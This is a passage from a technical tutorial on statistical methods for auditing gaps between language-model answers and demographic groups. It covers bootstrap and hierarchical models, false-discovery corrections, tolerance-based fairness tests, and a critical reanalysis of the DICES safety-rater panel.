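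In the audit, the shortfall in the total is smaller, because resampling both questions and templates counts the remaining noise more than once. The bootstrap standard error is about 0.027, and the interval is roughly 0.01 to 0.11. But five templates also give a poor estimate of how much templates vary. An interval based on the t distribution, which allows for that, runs from about −0.002 to 0.122 and so includes zero.

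The best remedy is to write more templates. With 50 templates and two answers to each question per template, the auditor still collects 10,000 answers, but the standard error falls to 0.017 and the bootstrap's shortfall falls to 2 per cent.

The sample size that matters is the number of distinct wordings, not the number of prompts. Debevc and colleagues sampled 300 configurations that varied the language, instructions, answer format and other features, using a design in which the levels of each feature appear about equally often. This design covers a large space of prompts with relatively few configurations. But the 300 configurations contain only 14 languages and five phrasings of the instruction, so resampling them as 300 independent units would understate the uncertainty about new phrasings.

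Shared effects matter less for comparisons between groups. If a template raises the model's rate of declining by 0.05, it raises the signed gap by 0.05 for both people over 55 and people under 30, so the difference between the two gaps doesn't change. Recalculating every group's gap from the same resample preserves this shared shift, whereas bootstrapping each group separately would lose it. Debevc and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they told models to answer as people with different politics. Changing the language often moved the answers by 0.5 to 0.8 points but usually left the political roles in the same order.

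### Paraphrases that ask something else

A bootstrap interval applies to new wordings only if the tested wordings are representative of them and ask for the same thing. One of the 50 wordings in *Bouba Beats Kiki* asks which item the model "would put first", and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered it almost entirely by alphabetical or numerical order. Those answers are sensible if the question is about sorting, but they don't measure preference.

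Like the prompt version that Messing excluded, a single wording of this kind can create much of the apparent wording noise. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the alphabetically earlier name 59 per cent of the time on average. If it did so every time under this wording and at a single lower rate under the other 49, that one wording would produce a standard deviation of about 0.06 across wordings.

Whether a paraphrase keeps its meaning also depends on the kind of item being compared. Another wording asks which of the two items has "a greater intrinsic value", which is a reasonable way to ask about names but comes close to asking which is larger when the items are numbers. The researchers generated the wordings for names and then swapped in the other nouns, which may partly explain why the results varied more between wordings for numbers than for names and cities.

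An auditor should have people check the paraphrases against each question before she sees the model's answers. If she removes wordings because their results look odd, she will underestimate the noise. The wording "please identify your preferred option" was also an occasional outlier for no obvious reason, but it should stay in because a real user might well write it.

It is harder to make paraphrases representative of how people word a request than to preserve its meaning. A language model that must avoid repeating its earlier paraphrases will produce an unusually varied and rather formal list. People over 55 who use an assistant may write shorter requests, with more context or more typing errors. The interval describes the wordings this paraphrasing method tends to produce, and it could be too wide or too narrow for the wordings those people use. Sampling from real requests would address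 this if the auditor can still match them to questions her respondents answered.

### Choosing between the bootstrap and a hierarchical model

The previous section's hierarchical model handles the same layers by estimating a variance for each. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026) compares ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap over single items, a cluster bootstrap and Bayesian hierarchical models on two question-answering tests and one test of AI agents. The first two methods ignore the structure of the data and produced biased estimates that could make models seem to differ when they do not.

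The cluster bootstrap accounted for the structure, but its estimates shifted substantially as the amount of data changed. In the agent test, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. The hierarchical model was also less biased on the question-answering tests.

Stability alone is weak evidence that an estimate is right, because a strong prior makes estimates stable even when the prior is wrong. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that prior information stabilizes results when a task has few questions, but that this information can be hard to quantify and the models take more computation to fit.

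The cluster bootstrap is better when an auditor has many questions and wordings, wants a result such as a rank, or doubts that the gaps follow a normal distribution. The hierarchical model is better when data are sparse or uneven, or when she needs the separate variance components to plan her next audit. With five shared templates, the hierarchical model is better because it can represent uncertainty about how much templates vary. But the width of its interval will depend heavily on the prior for that variation, so she should report the result under several priors.

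### Wording noise against output sampling

As in the audit, averaging increases the importance of wording relative to output sampling. Blumer and colleagues attribute 1 to 20 per cent of the total variance to wording and 51 to 92 per cent to noise, but these shares are for one pair under one wording. Averaging over 200 pairs divides the noise variance by 200 but does not reduce the effect of a shared wording. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and numbers, the noise variance falls from 0.051 to 0.0003, while the wording variance stays at 0.006, about twenty times as large.

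Debevc and colleagues separated the two sources of variance more cleanly. They tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and recorded the probability of each answer instead of sampling answers. From these probabilities they could split the total variance in a model's score into the variance from repeating the test with the same prompt and the variance in its expected score between prompts.

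If a model answered at random, its score on the economic axis would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Changing the language often moved the results by only 0.5 to 0.8 points. But averaging ten runs in one language would reduce the random standard deviation to about 0.6 points, and the choice of language would then matter at least as much. A translation can also change a statement's content, so not all of the language effect is strictly wording noise.

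For the larger models, lowering the temperature reduced the random variation between answers but increased the differences between prompts. The total variation stayed roughly the same, so the scores were no more reliable. In Miller's example, variance between repeated answers became variance between questions at zero temperature, while here it became variance between prompts. An auditor who sees identical answers at zero temperature may therefore be seeing an effect of her particular wording.

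*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* reports that prompts accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in the originality of ideas, and repeated sampling for 11 per cent. Prompts did not matter more than repeated sampling for the number of ideas. Five of the ten prompts used deliberate strategies, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. Minor rewordings scored about the same as the original prompt, so the 36 per cent mostly reflects different instructions rather than paraphrases.

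Leaving a level out of a bootstrap can make the interval too narrow. For that 36 per cent, the researchers resampled answers within each combination of model and prompt, which kept the ten prompts fixed, and obtained an interval of 35.8 to 37.1 per cent. If the ten prompts were a random sample with normally distributed effects, the uncertainty about their variance alone would widen the interval to about 21 to 66 per cent.

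## Auditing many groups at once: control of false discoveries

Resampling the right units gives an auditor a sound p-value for one group. If she calculates one for each of the 60 groups in OpinionQA, she has a further problem. Suppose no group has a gap and the 60 tests are independent. At the 5 per cent threshold she will get 60 × 0.05 = 3 false positives on average, and the probability of at least one is

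1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 0.95

Corrections for multiple testing limit one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results the auditor declares significant, where the share counts as zero if she declares none.

### One list of p-values, three procedures

Suppose the auditor compares the model with ten groups. The p-value for people over 55 is 0.0002, as in the first section, and the p-values for the other nine groups are larger, as the table below shows.

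The Bonferroni procedure divides the threshold by the number of tests, m, so the auditor flags every group with a p-value of at most 0.05/m. The chance of at least one false positive is no greater than the sum of the chances of a false positive in each test, which is at most m × 0.05/m, or 5 per cent.

To apply the Holm procedure, she sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. She compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one above its limit. She flags every group whose p-value came before that one.

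For the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, she sorts the p-values in the same way and compares the p-value at rank k with 0.05 × k/m. She finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below this limit, then flags that group and every group with a smaller p-value.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
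| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, the auditor would flag seven groups. With Bonferroni she flags two. With Holm she flags three, because the fourth p-value, 0.012, is above its limit of 0.0071. With Benjamini–Hochberg she flags six. The fifth p-value exceeds its limit, but the sixth does not, so she flags both.

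Bonferroni and Holm both keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5 per cent, however the tests depend on one another. Holm never flags fewer groups than Bonferroni, so it is the better choice for significance tests. Bonferroni is easier to convert into confidence intervals; for example, ten 99.5 per cent intervals will all contain their true gaps at least 95 per cent of the time.

Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate. That rate is an average over many audits, so it doesn't mean that 5 per cent of these six flags are false. It also applies to the whole list, and groups near the bottom are more likely to be false positives than those at the top, so an auditor can't pick one group and claim a 5 per cent error rate for it.

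Benjamini–Hochberg suits screening, where a false flag leads only to an unneeded follow-up study. Holm is safer for a published claim that a model diverges from a named group. In this example, the auditor could publish claims about three groups and collect fresh data on the other three. If she then tests only those three on the new data, the strictest Holm limit is 0.05/3, or 0.017, instead of 0.005.

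### The audit by Cherian and Candès

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, worked out a general method for finding groups that a prediction algorithm serves badly. They define a group's disparity as

D(G) = average of L in group G − θ

where L is a score for each person, such as 1 if the algorithm wrongly labels her high-risk, and θ is a target, such as the average over everyone. The auditor also chooses a tolerance t, the largest disparity she considers acceptable. For each group, the null hypothesis is that D(G) is at most t. The p-values come from a bootstrap over people, which recalculates every group's disparity in each resample, along with the target if it is an estimate. The median distance between a group's recalculated disparities and the original one, divided by 0.674, is the standard error, s(G), if the errors follow a normal distribution.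 The p-value uses the disparity observed in the original data:

p(G) = 1 − Φ([D(G) − t]/s(G))

The auditor then applies Benjamini–Hochberg to these p-values. Cherian and Candès prove that in large samples this controls the false discovery rate if no person belongs to more than one group, which makes the tests independent. They prove the same when groups overlap in any way, provided L can only be 0 or 1. In that case the tests have a form of positive dependence, and Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate under such dependence. Both proofs assume that the auditor knows the target in advance and that no group is vanishingly small.

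The researchers expect the method to work with an estimated target, although their proofs do not cover that case. They checked this by predicting incomes from Californian census data, with between 100 and 3,200 people in the audit. The false discovery rate stayed well below the 10 per cent they had allowed, even in the tasks that violated the proof's assumptions.

The researchers' main example is COMPAS, an algorithm that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. They used data that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained on 6,781 defendants' scores and whether each defendant reoffended within two years. They grouped defendants by race, sex and age (58 groups in one passage, 48 in another) and looked for groups with false positive rates more than 5 percentage points above the average. A false positive is a defendant whom COMPAS labelled high-risk but who did not reoffend. With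 the false discovery rate set at 10 per cent, they flagged nearly every group under 25. Earlier work had found a high false positive rate among African-American defendants, which the researchers traced mainly to the younger ones.

### Bounds that hold for every group at once

An auditor may also want to show that no group is badly served. Cherian and Candès treat this as a separate task with a stricter standard, because a false assurance does more harm than a false flag. In each bootstrap resample, they recalculate every group's disparity and record the largest difference from the original, scaled so that tiny groups don't dominate. The 95th percentile of these maxima gives a margin of error for all groups at once.

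They tried this on a model that predicts a range for each outcome, where the range is supposed to contain the outcome 90 per cent of the time. The model's input runs from 0 to 5, and they treated all 1,275 intervals with endpoints at multiples of 0.1 as groups. They could state with 95 per cent confidence that the predicted range contained the outcome at least 80.2 per cent of the time in every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0 per cent in every interval of length 2. Since all the bounds hold simultaneously, an auditor can look for the worst group after seeing the results and still trust its bound.

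The guarantee is for large samples. In simulations with a target of 90 per cent, all the bounds held in only 82 to 84 per cent of trials with 100 data points and in 88 to 91 per cent with 1,600.

### What overlap does to the tests

When groups overlap, their sampling errors are correlated. A survey that happens to include unusually cautious women over 55 will overstate caution both in that group and among women in general. If women over 55 make up 40 per cent of the women surveyed and opinions vary equally in both groups, the sampling errors of the two averages have a correlation of √0.4, or about 0.63. In a preference audit, the gaps between the model and each group are also correlated because any error in the model's average shifts every gap by the same amount.

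Dependence doesn't change the average number of false positives, but it makes them come in clusters. If 60 tests were perfectly correlated, all 60 would be false positives 5 per cent of the time and none would be the rest of the time, which still averages three. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive would be about two in three, compared with 95 per cent for independent tests. Significant gaps in several related groups therefore don't corroborate one another as separate studies would.

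In the COMPAS data, Cherian and Candès also looked for groups in which a high-risk label was correct less often than average, and flagged women, women under 25 and Caucasian women under 25. Each group contains the next, so the three flags may reflect one disparity. Likewise, if a model has a gap of 0.10 with women over 55 and none with younger women, its gap with all women is 0.04, and a flag for "women" would be correct on average but misleading about who is affected.

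Bonferroni and Holm are stricter than necessary when tests overlap. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) accounted for the overlap by simulating the distribution of the largest result across all their tests. They had language models rate 10,000 fictional Indian people with six attributes, such as caste and gender identity. For 738 pairs of attribute values, they tested whether the combined effect on the ratings differed from the sum of the two separate effects. They then created 2,000 datasets with no such interactions and recorded the largest standardised difference in each. A pair counted as significant only if its own standardised difference exceeded 95 per cent of these maxima.

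On average across 13 open models, 22 of the 738 pairs were flagged. A third of the flags came from 12 pairs that combined gender identity with sexual orientation. Rahul and colleagues caution that the flags are not independent findings, because one strong combination distorts the results for others that share an attribute with it. The three strongest pairs mostly recurred with a fresh sample of invented people. When the researchers reworded the prompts, the same pairs still showed interactions, but the direction could change. The evidence for persistence therefore applies to which pairs depart from additivity, but not to the direction of the departure.

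They also showed that an unsuitable null hypothesis can create far more false positives than the number of tests would suggest. Many audits count a combination of attributes as special if it lies further from the average than each attribute does alone, and test this against data with shuffled identities. But two separate effects can add up to such a distance without interacting. In simulated data without interactions, this method produced 66.1 false flags per dataset. When the researchers tested the same measure against data that preserved the separate effects, the number fell to 0.03.

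### A tolerance instead of zero

A model and a group of people almost never have exactly the same average preference. In an audit with 10,000 questions, a true gap of 0.01 would be about six standard errors from zero. With enough data, an auditor who tests against zero will flag nearly every group. Those flags are true discoveries in the statistical sense, so correcting for false discoveries won't remove them, but she can't tell from them which gaps are worth acting on.

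Testing against a tolerance asks whether a gap is large enough to matter. In the audit of people over 55, the gap is 0.06 with a standard error of 0.016. With a tolerance of 0.02, the one-sided p-value is

1 − Φ((0.06 − 0.02)/0.016) = 0.007

so there is good evidence that the gap is too large. With a tolerance of 0.05 the p-value is 0.27, and the auditor can't tell. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is 0.033, which is the largest tolerance she can show the gap to exceed. If this were one of 60 groups and she used Bonferroni, the bound would fall to 0.009.

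A tolerance also lowers the rate of false flags below the nominal rate, because groups well inside the tolerance tend to have p-values close to 1. This is why the false discovery rate in the Californian income data was low. However, failing to show that a gap exceeds the tolerance is not evidence that the gap is within it.

The tolerance can decide the result, so the auditor has to choose it before seeing the data, preferably with the principals concerned. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) gives an example from COMPAS. A high-risk label was correct more often for African-American than for Caucasian defendants, with a 90 per cent lower bound of 2.51 percentage points on the difference. This bound exceeds a tolerance of 1 point but not one of 3.

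### Audits without a bootstrap

Two papers from 2026 replace the bootstrap with empirical likelihood. This method assigns each data point a weight and finds the weights closest to equal that make the weighted disparity match the null hypothesis. The more unequal the weights have to be, the stronger the evidence against that hypothesis. A standard formula converts the result into a p-value without resampling.

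*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain in speed over the bootstrap. In simulations with ten groups and 4,000 data points, the bootstrap took 50 minutes, empirical likelihood took 28 minutes, and a simplified version of it took about two seconds. The 95 per cent confidence regions from empirical likelihood contained the true disparities 94 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 89 to 93 per cent for the bootstrap. In theory, the bootstrap's shortfall should disappear as the sample grows, but it persisted between 2,000 and 8,000 data points. This may be due to how the comparison was set up. For example, two one-sided 95 per cent bounds used together as an interval would contain the true value only about 90 per cent of the time.

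They also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to their p-values at the 5 per cent level, with a tolerance of 0.05. The false discovery rate never exceeded 1.6 per cent. The procedure detected 76 per cent of violations when the true disparities were 0.125 and 0.375, and 93 per cent when they were 0.175 and 0.525. But the simulation had only two groups, so it is a weak test of a correction meant for many groups.

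The simulation for the tolerance-based audit is better. It divides 1,000 data points among 26 separate groups, with a tolerance of 0.25, and compares a strict test for formal findings with two screening tests that are meant to miss fewer violations. All the tests used Benjamini–Hochberg at 5 per cent. The results below are for normally distributed data.

| Test | Audits with a false flag, all groups exactly at the tolerance | Violations detected, all groups 0.25 above it | Violations detected, all groups 0.50 above it |
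|---|---|---|---|
| Strict empirical-likelihood test | 5% | 29% | 91% |
| One-sided t-test | 3% | 25% | 90% |
| Screening test | 27% | 32% | 89% |
| Stronger screening test | 90% | 59% | 95% |

With 100 simulated audits, the 5 per cent in the first row has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The strict test controls false discoveries, but the correction makes it considerably less likely to detect real violations. With about 38 people per group, a single uncorrected test would detect an excess of 0.25 about 46 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent after correction. On skewed data the strict test had a clearer advantage over the t-test. When every group was 0.10 above the tolerance, it detected 60 per cent of violations and the t-test detected 28 per cent.

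The screening tests are harder to recommend. Part of their evidence comes from comparing two random halves of the same group, which carries no information about the group's disparity. For large samples, the paper's formula for the stronger test is equivalent to running an ordinary one-sided test at 8 per cent and then also flagging a random 5 per cent of the remaining groups. An ordinary test at 12.6 per cent would have the same error rate at the tolerance, detect more violations and raise fewer false alarms for groups below the tolerance. An auditor who wants a more sensitive screen can allow a higher false discovery rate instead.

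Another problem is that Tang and colleagues' COMPAS analysis appears to leave out the sampling error in the Caucasian benchmark. Their empirical-likelihood interval for the difference runs from 2.2 to 5.5 points, which implies a standard error of about 1 point, roughly that of a single percentage based on all 2,174 defendants. The theory of the tolerance-based audit also assumes that the benchmark's error is negligible. Tang and colleagues present their lower bound of 2.51 points for the same difference as stronger than the 1.87 that Cherian and Candès had obtained. But if 800 Caucasian defendants supplied the benchmark, including its error would lower the 2.51 to about 1.3. Cherian and Candès's bound already allows for this error because they recalculate the benchmark in every resample.

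### From prediction errors to preference gaps

In a preference audit, the model's average answer takes the place of the benchmark, and it has sampling error too. More fundamentally, these fairness audits assume that every data point is independent, but in a survey each respondent answers many questions and each question receives many answers. The auditor therefore needs a cluster bootstrap that draws whole respondents and whole questions, and recalculates every group's gap from the same draw. She can then use the spread of each group's gap across draws as s(G) in the formula above. If gaps in both directions matter, she needs a test in each direction for every group.

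A correction for multiple tests can't make up for a standard error that is too small. If the auditor tested 60 groups whose true gaps are zero and used the pseudoreplicated standard error of 0.004 instead of 0.016, she would falsely flag about 24 of them even after a Bonferroni correction.

The proof for overlapping groups doesn't fully apply here either, because a respondent's average over 100 questions is not a 0-or-1 outcome and the model's average is an estimate. Benjamini–Hochberg will probably still work for one-sided tests, since shared respondents and shared model answers move the gaps in the same direction. Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a version that divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m and is valid under any dependence. Its stricter limits make gaps much harder to detect. For the ten p-values above, the divisor is 2.93, and only people over 55 remain flagged.

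### Fixing the family of tests

Models and measures multiply the number of tests, as groups do. An auditor who compares 60 groups with seven models on three measures carries out 1,260 tests and should expect 63 false positives if there are no gaps. The p-value of 0.0002 for people over 55 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 60 tests but not for 1,260. She has to decide in advance which tests belong to the family and correct for all of them, including those she doesn't report. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) follows this rule when it applies Benjamini–Hochberg to a complete list of documents fixed beforehand.

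With Benjamini–Hochberg, adding tests can make other results significant. Suppose the auditor adds seven subgroups of people over 55 to her list of ten groups, and all seven have p-values below 0.0002. The group with a p-value of 0.041 moves from rank 7 of 10 to rank 14 of 17, and its limit rises from 0.035 to 0.0412. She would now flag that group, although its data have not changed.

Searching the data for interesting groups also counts as testing. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), on failures of language models, stresses that researchers must keep the search for candidate groups separate from the test that validates them. Cherian and Candès suggest using one half of the data to find groups and the other half to test them. In a preference audit, the second half should have new questions as well as new respondents. Otherwise, a group that stood out because of the questions chosen will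 stand out again.

A correction can also leave an auditor with nothing to report. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) compares error rates across three language groups in a video moderation system. The largest difference in false positive rates was 8 percentage points, but none of the six comparisons was significant, with or without a Holm correction. One group had only 12 harmless items, and the chance of detecting a difference of the observed size was about 11 per cent. The lack of significant differences is therefore very weak evidence that the system treats the groups alike.

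The auditor can lose less power by keeping the family of tests small. If her main question is whether the model diverges from people over 55, she can preregister that test and use the full 5 per cent threshold for it. The other 59 groups then form a separate family, which she should report as screening. She can also use partial pooling, which adjusts the group estimates instead of the thresholds.

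## One panel of safety raters, analysed twice

If two groups' average answers differ by 0.20, any answer an AI system gives is at least 0.10 away from one of them. If the groups have the same average answer, the system is equally far from both, and any apparent difference in the gaps is noise in the human data. An auditor who claims that a system diverges more from one group than from another therefore needs evidence that the groups differ.

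*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides unusually rich data for this purpose, but its DICES-350 panel is small enough that the conclusions depend heavily on the method of analysis.

### 350 conversations and 104 raters

The conversations come from a collection of about 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers picked 350, half previously labelled safe and half unsafe. All 123 raters, who lived in the United States, judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. Any "yes" made the overall rating unsafe, and if there was no "yes", any "unsure" made it unsure. Just over 60 per cent of the final ratings were safe, 33 per cent unsafe and 6 per cent unsure.

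Most such datasets have three to five raters per item. In this one, every rater rated every conversation, so differences between groups cannot arise from seeing different conversations. But because a single yes labels a conversation unsafe, a few careless answers can produce many unsafe labels. A rater who said yes at random to 2.5 per cent of the questions would label a third of the conversations unsafe, which is the panel's actual rate.

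The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, and kept 104. They removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and none of the 22 Latine raters. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) lists unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one of the warning signs, which were followed by a manual check. This criterion is risky in a study of disagreement because it can remove people who hold a minority view and make the remaining raters look more united.

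Homan and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a conversation in which the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agrees to wait. Of the 23 Black raters, 70 per cent called the reply unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 White raters. On its own this difference has a p-value of about 0.02, but among 350 conversations chance could produce about seven differences that large even if the two groups did not differ. The historical explanation is plausible, but one conversation chosen as an illustration is not enough to test it.

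### Cohesion within a group and across its border

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, looked for groups whose members agree more with one another than with everyone else. They measured in-group cohesion mainly with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if all raters agree and about 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. With the panel's mix of safe, unsafe and unsure ratings, two raters would disagree by chance on about 53 per cent of conversations. An alpha of 0.17, which is typical for this panel, means they actually disagree on about 44 per cent.

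Cross-group cohesion is the same calculation for pairs with one rater inside the group and one outside it. The group association index divides one by the other:

ratio = in-group cohesion / cross-group cohesion

A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. A ratio below 1 means the reverse, which could happen if the group combines several kinds of people. Dividing by cross-group cohesion is useful because some groups agree well with everybody. Latine women had the highest in-group cohesion in the panel but also the highest cross-group cohesion, so their ratio was smaller than that of White men.

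| Group | Raters | In-group cohesion | Cross-group cohesion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

The ratio is a poor measure of which group is more cautious, because alpha corrects for how often raters choose each answer. Two groups could pick out the same conversations as the most dangerous even if one called far more conversations unsafe. An auditor who wants to measure the gap in average answers needs a different statistic.

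### Shuffling the raters' profiles

The 36,400 ratings are not independent, because each rater supplied 350 of them and each conversation received 104. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore used a permutation test similar to the permutation baseline for OpinionQA's groups. They shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters, kept each rater's 350 ratings together and recalculated the cohesion measures after every shuffle. This preserves the dependence between ratings without requiring a model of it.

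The panel yields 20 groups: three by age, two by gender, five by race and ten by race and gender together. Seventeen of the 60 results for in-group cohesion, cross-group cohesion and their ratio were significant at the 0.05 level before correction, including all five ratios in the table. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, two remained significant: the ratio for White men and the cross-group cohesion of Latine women. No result for age or gender alone was significant even before correction.

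Three more measures for White men survived, including the average share of the group that chose its most popular answer (83.5 per cent). These add less support than they seem to, because White men called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe, compared with about twice as often for the whole panel. A group that mostly gives one answer will look united on any measure that does not correct for this.

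The p-values are also smaller than they should be. The formula counts only the shuffles that lie further from the median than the observed value on the same side, and it never doubles the result, so no p-value can exceed 0.5. If demographics made no difference, p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and one in ten would fall below 0.05. Chance alone would then produce about six significant results in 60 instead of three. Because the correction uses these p-values, it controls the false discovery rate at about 10 per cent instead of 5. The paper marks results only as significant or not, so a reader can't tell whether 1.262 would still be significant in a proper two-sided test.

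Nine White men form only 36 pairs, and each man belongs to eight of them. If one man's agreement with the other eight had been 0.10 lower on the alpha scale, in-group cohesion would have fallen by about 0.02 and the ratio would have dropped to about 1.13.

Prabhakaran and colleagues then use the largest ratio on each dimension to judge how much that dimension matters, and conclude that recruiters should prioritise race and gender over age. They treat this maximum as significant whenever the ratio is significant for that group alone. But the largest of ten noisy ratios tends to be high by chance, more so than the largest of three. The right comparison is with the largest ratio in each shuffle, as in the simulations that Rahul and colleagues ran for pairs of attributes.

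The number of raters affects which results remain significant after the correction as much as the size of the difference does. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed D3, a set of 4,554 social media comments that about 4,300 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness. Raters aged 18 to 30 had a ratio of only 1.068, but it remained significant because the group had about 2,000 members. A large ratio can be misleading. Raters over 50 from the Chinese cultural sphere had a ratio of 2.225, mostly because their agreement with outsiders was very low, at 0.061, and their agreement with one another was not significantly high.

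### What the shuffles leave fixed

The permutation shuffles the raters but not the conversations, so a significant result is evidence only about these 350 conversations. Nearly 22 per cent of them concern race and 14 per cent politics, and all come from attempts to provoke the chatbot. White male raters might not stand out if the conversations were ordinary requests for recipes or medical advice.

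An auditor could check part of this with the existing data by splitting the conversations in half by topic or by bootstrapping them. Both checks would still cover only provoked conversations and the same nine men.

### A multilevel model of the same ratings

The analysis by Homan and colleagues includes the DICES-350 panel as the third of three phases. In the other two, people in India and the United States rated 990 conversations. The three phases total 252 raters, 1,340 conversations and 101,286 ratings, and the panel contributed 36 per cent of the ratings.

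They treated safe, unsure and unsafe as an ordered scale. In their model every rating comes from a hidden score:

score = rater effect + conversation effect + demographic terms + random error

The random error has a standard deviation of 1. A score below the lower of two thresholds produces the answer "safe", a score above the higher one produces "unsafe", and a score in between produces "unsure". The rater effect captures how cautious a person is in general, and the conversation effect captures how dangerous a conversation looks to raters overall. The model treats both as random effects, which avoids pseudoreplication.

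Homan and colleagues compared three models. The null model has only rater and conversation effects. The additive model adds one effect each for race, gender, age, education and phase. The intersectional model lets the effects of gender, age, education and phase differ by race. They estimated how well each model predicts ratings that were not used to fit it, by summing the logarithm of the probability it assigned to each rating.

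| Model | Predictive score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Null | −56,412 |
| Additive | −47,374 |
| Intersectional | −47,349 |

The large change in score from the null to the additive model probably doesn't reflect better prediction. Of the 252 raters, 44 did not report their race, and regression software normally drops such people from any model that includes race. The score is a sum of negative terms over the ratings, so dropping ratings moves it closer to zero. It shrank by 16 per cent, close to the 17 per cent of raters who did not report their race. Demographics could hardly have improved prediction that much, since the null model already estimates each rater's caution from about 400 of their own ratings.

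The additive and intersectional models use the same predictors and presumably the same ratings, so their scores can be compared. The scores differ by 25 points over tens of thousands of ratings, and the paper gives no standard error for the difference. Homan and colleagues describe the two models' predictive power as roughly equal. Individual differences mattered more than group differences in a separate comparison on conversations that experts had graded for severity. Letting each rater react differently to severity improved the score by about 39 points, while adding racial intersections improved it by 4 to 6.

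This kind of comparison is not well suited to the question, because it leaves out single ratings and predicts them partly from the same person's other ratings. Leaving out whole raters would test whether knowing a new rater's race and gender helps to predict their ratings.

### Race, gender and their intersections

The estimates below are shifts in the hidden score, where a positive number means a greater tendency to say "unsafe". The paper exponentiates most of them and reports them as odds ratios. Exponentiated estimates are odds ratios in a logistic model, but this is a probit model, so the table converts them back to shifts.

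| Estimate | Shift | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| South Asian compared with White raters | 1.12 | 0.78 to 1.48 |
| East Asian compared with White raters | −0.64 | −1.01 to −0.27 |
| Latine compared with White raters | 0.25 | −0.12 to 0.62 |
| Black compared with White raters | 0.13 | −0.24 to 0.53 |
| Women compared with men | 0.22 | −0.02 to 0.46 |
| Extra effect of being a woman, East Asian raters | −0.77 | −1.46 to −0.08 |
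| Extra effect of being a woman, South Asian raters | 0.45 | −0.14 to 1.04 |
| Extra effect of being a woman, Black raters | −0.29 | −1.02 to 0.45 |
| Extra effect of being a woman, Latine raters | −0.03 | −0.67 to 0.63 |

The first five rows come from the additive model and the last four from the intersectional one. An extra effect is the difference between women and men in that row's group minus the same difference among White raters. White women scored 0.24 higher than White men. Adding the extra effect for East Asian women to this difference shows that they scored about 0.52 lower than East Asian men.

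In Homan and colleagues' additive model, the intervals for South Asian and East Asian raters are far from zero, which contradicts their conclusion that race affects ratings only in combination with other attributes. In the intersectional model, the main-effect terms for race describe only college-educated men in the first phase, so weak terms there do not mean that race has no overall effect. The South Asian estimate may partly reflect country instead of race, because the researchers recruited in India for two of the phases and the model has no term for location.

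The paper also reports that East Asian women were 53.5 per cent less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. That figure comes from exponentiating the extra effect alone, which compares two gender differences rather than East Asian women with White men. Adding up the relevant terms puts East Asian women 0.66 below White men in the first phase but 0.05 above them in the third, so the model gives almost no difference between the two groups on the DICES-350 conversations.

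The model has no term that lets the difference between racial groups vary from one conversation to another, but this omission probably does little harm. In the audit of people over 55, a missing term of this kind made the standard error much too small. Here, the small number of raters limits precision more than the number of conversations does. If the difference between two groups varied across conversations with a standard deviation of 0.15, a sample of 350 conversations would contribute only 0.008 to the standard error. Nine raters whose own rates of saying "unsafe" varied with a standard deviation of 0.20 would contribute 0.067.

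### Where the two analyses agree

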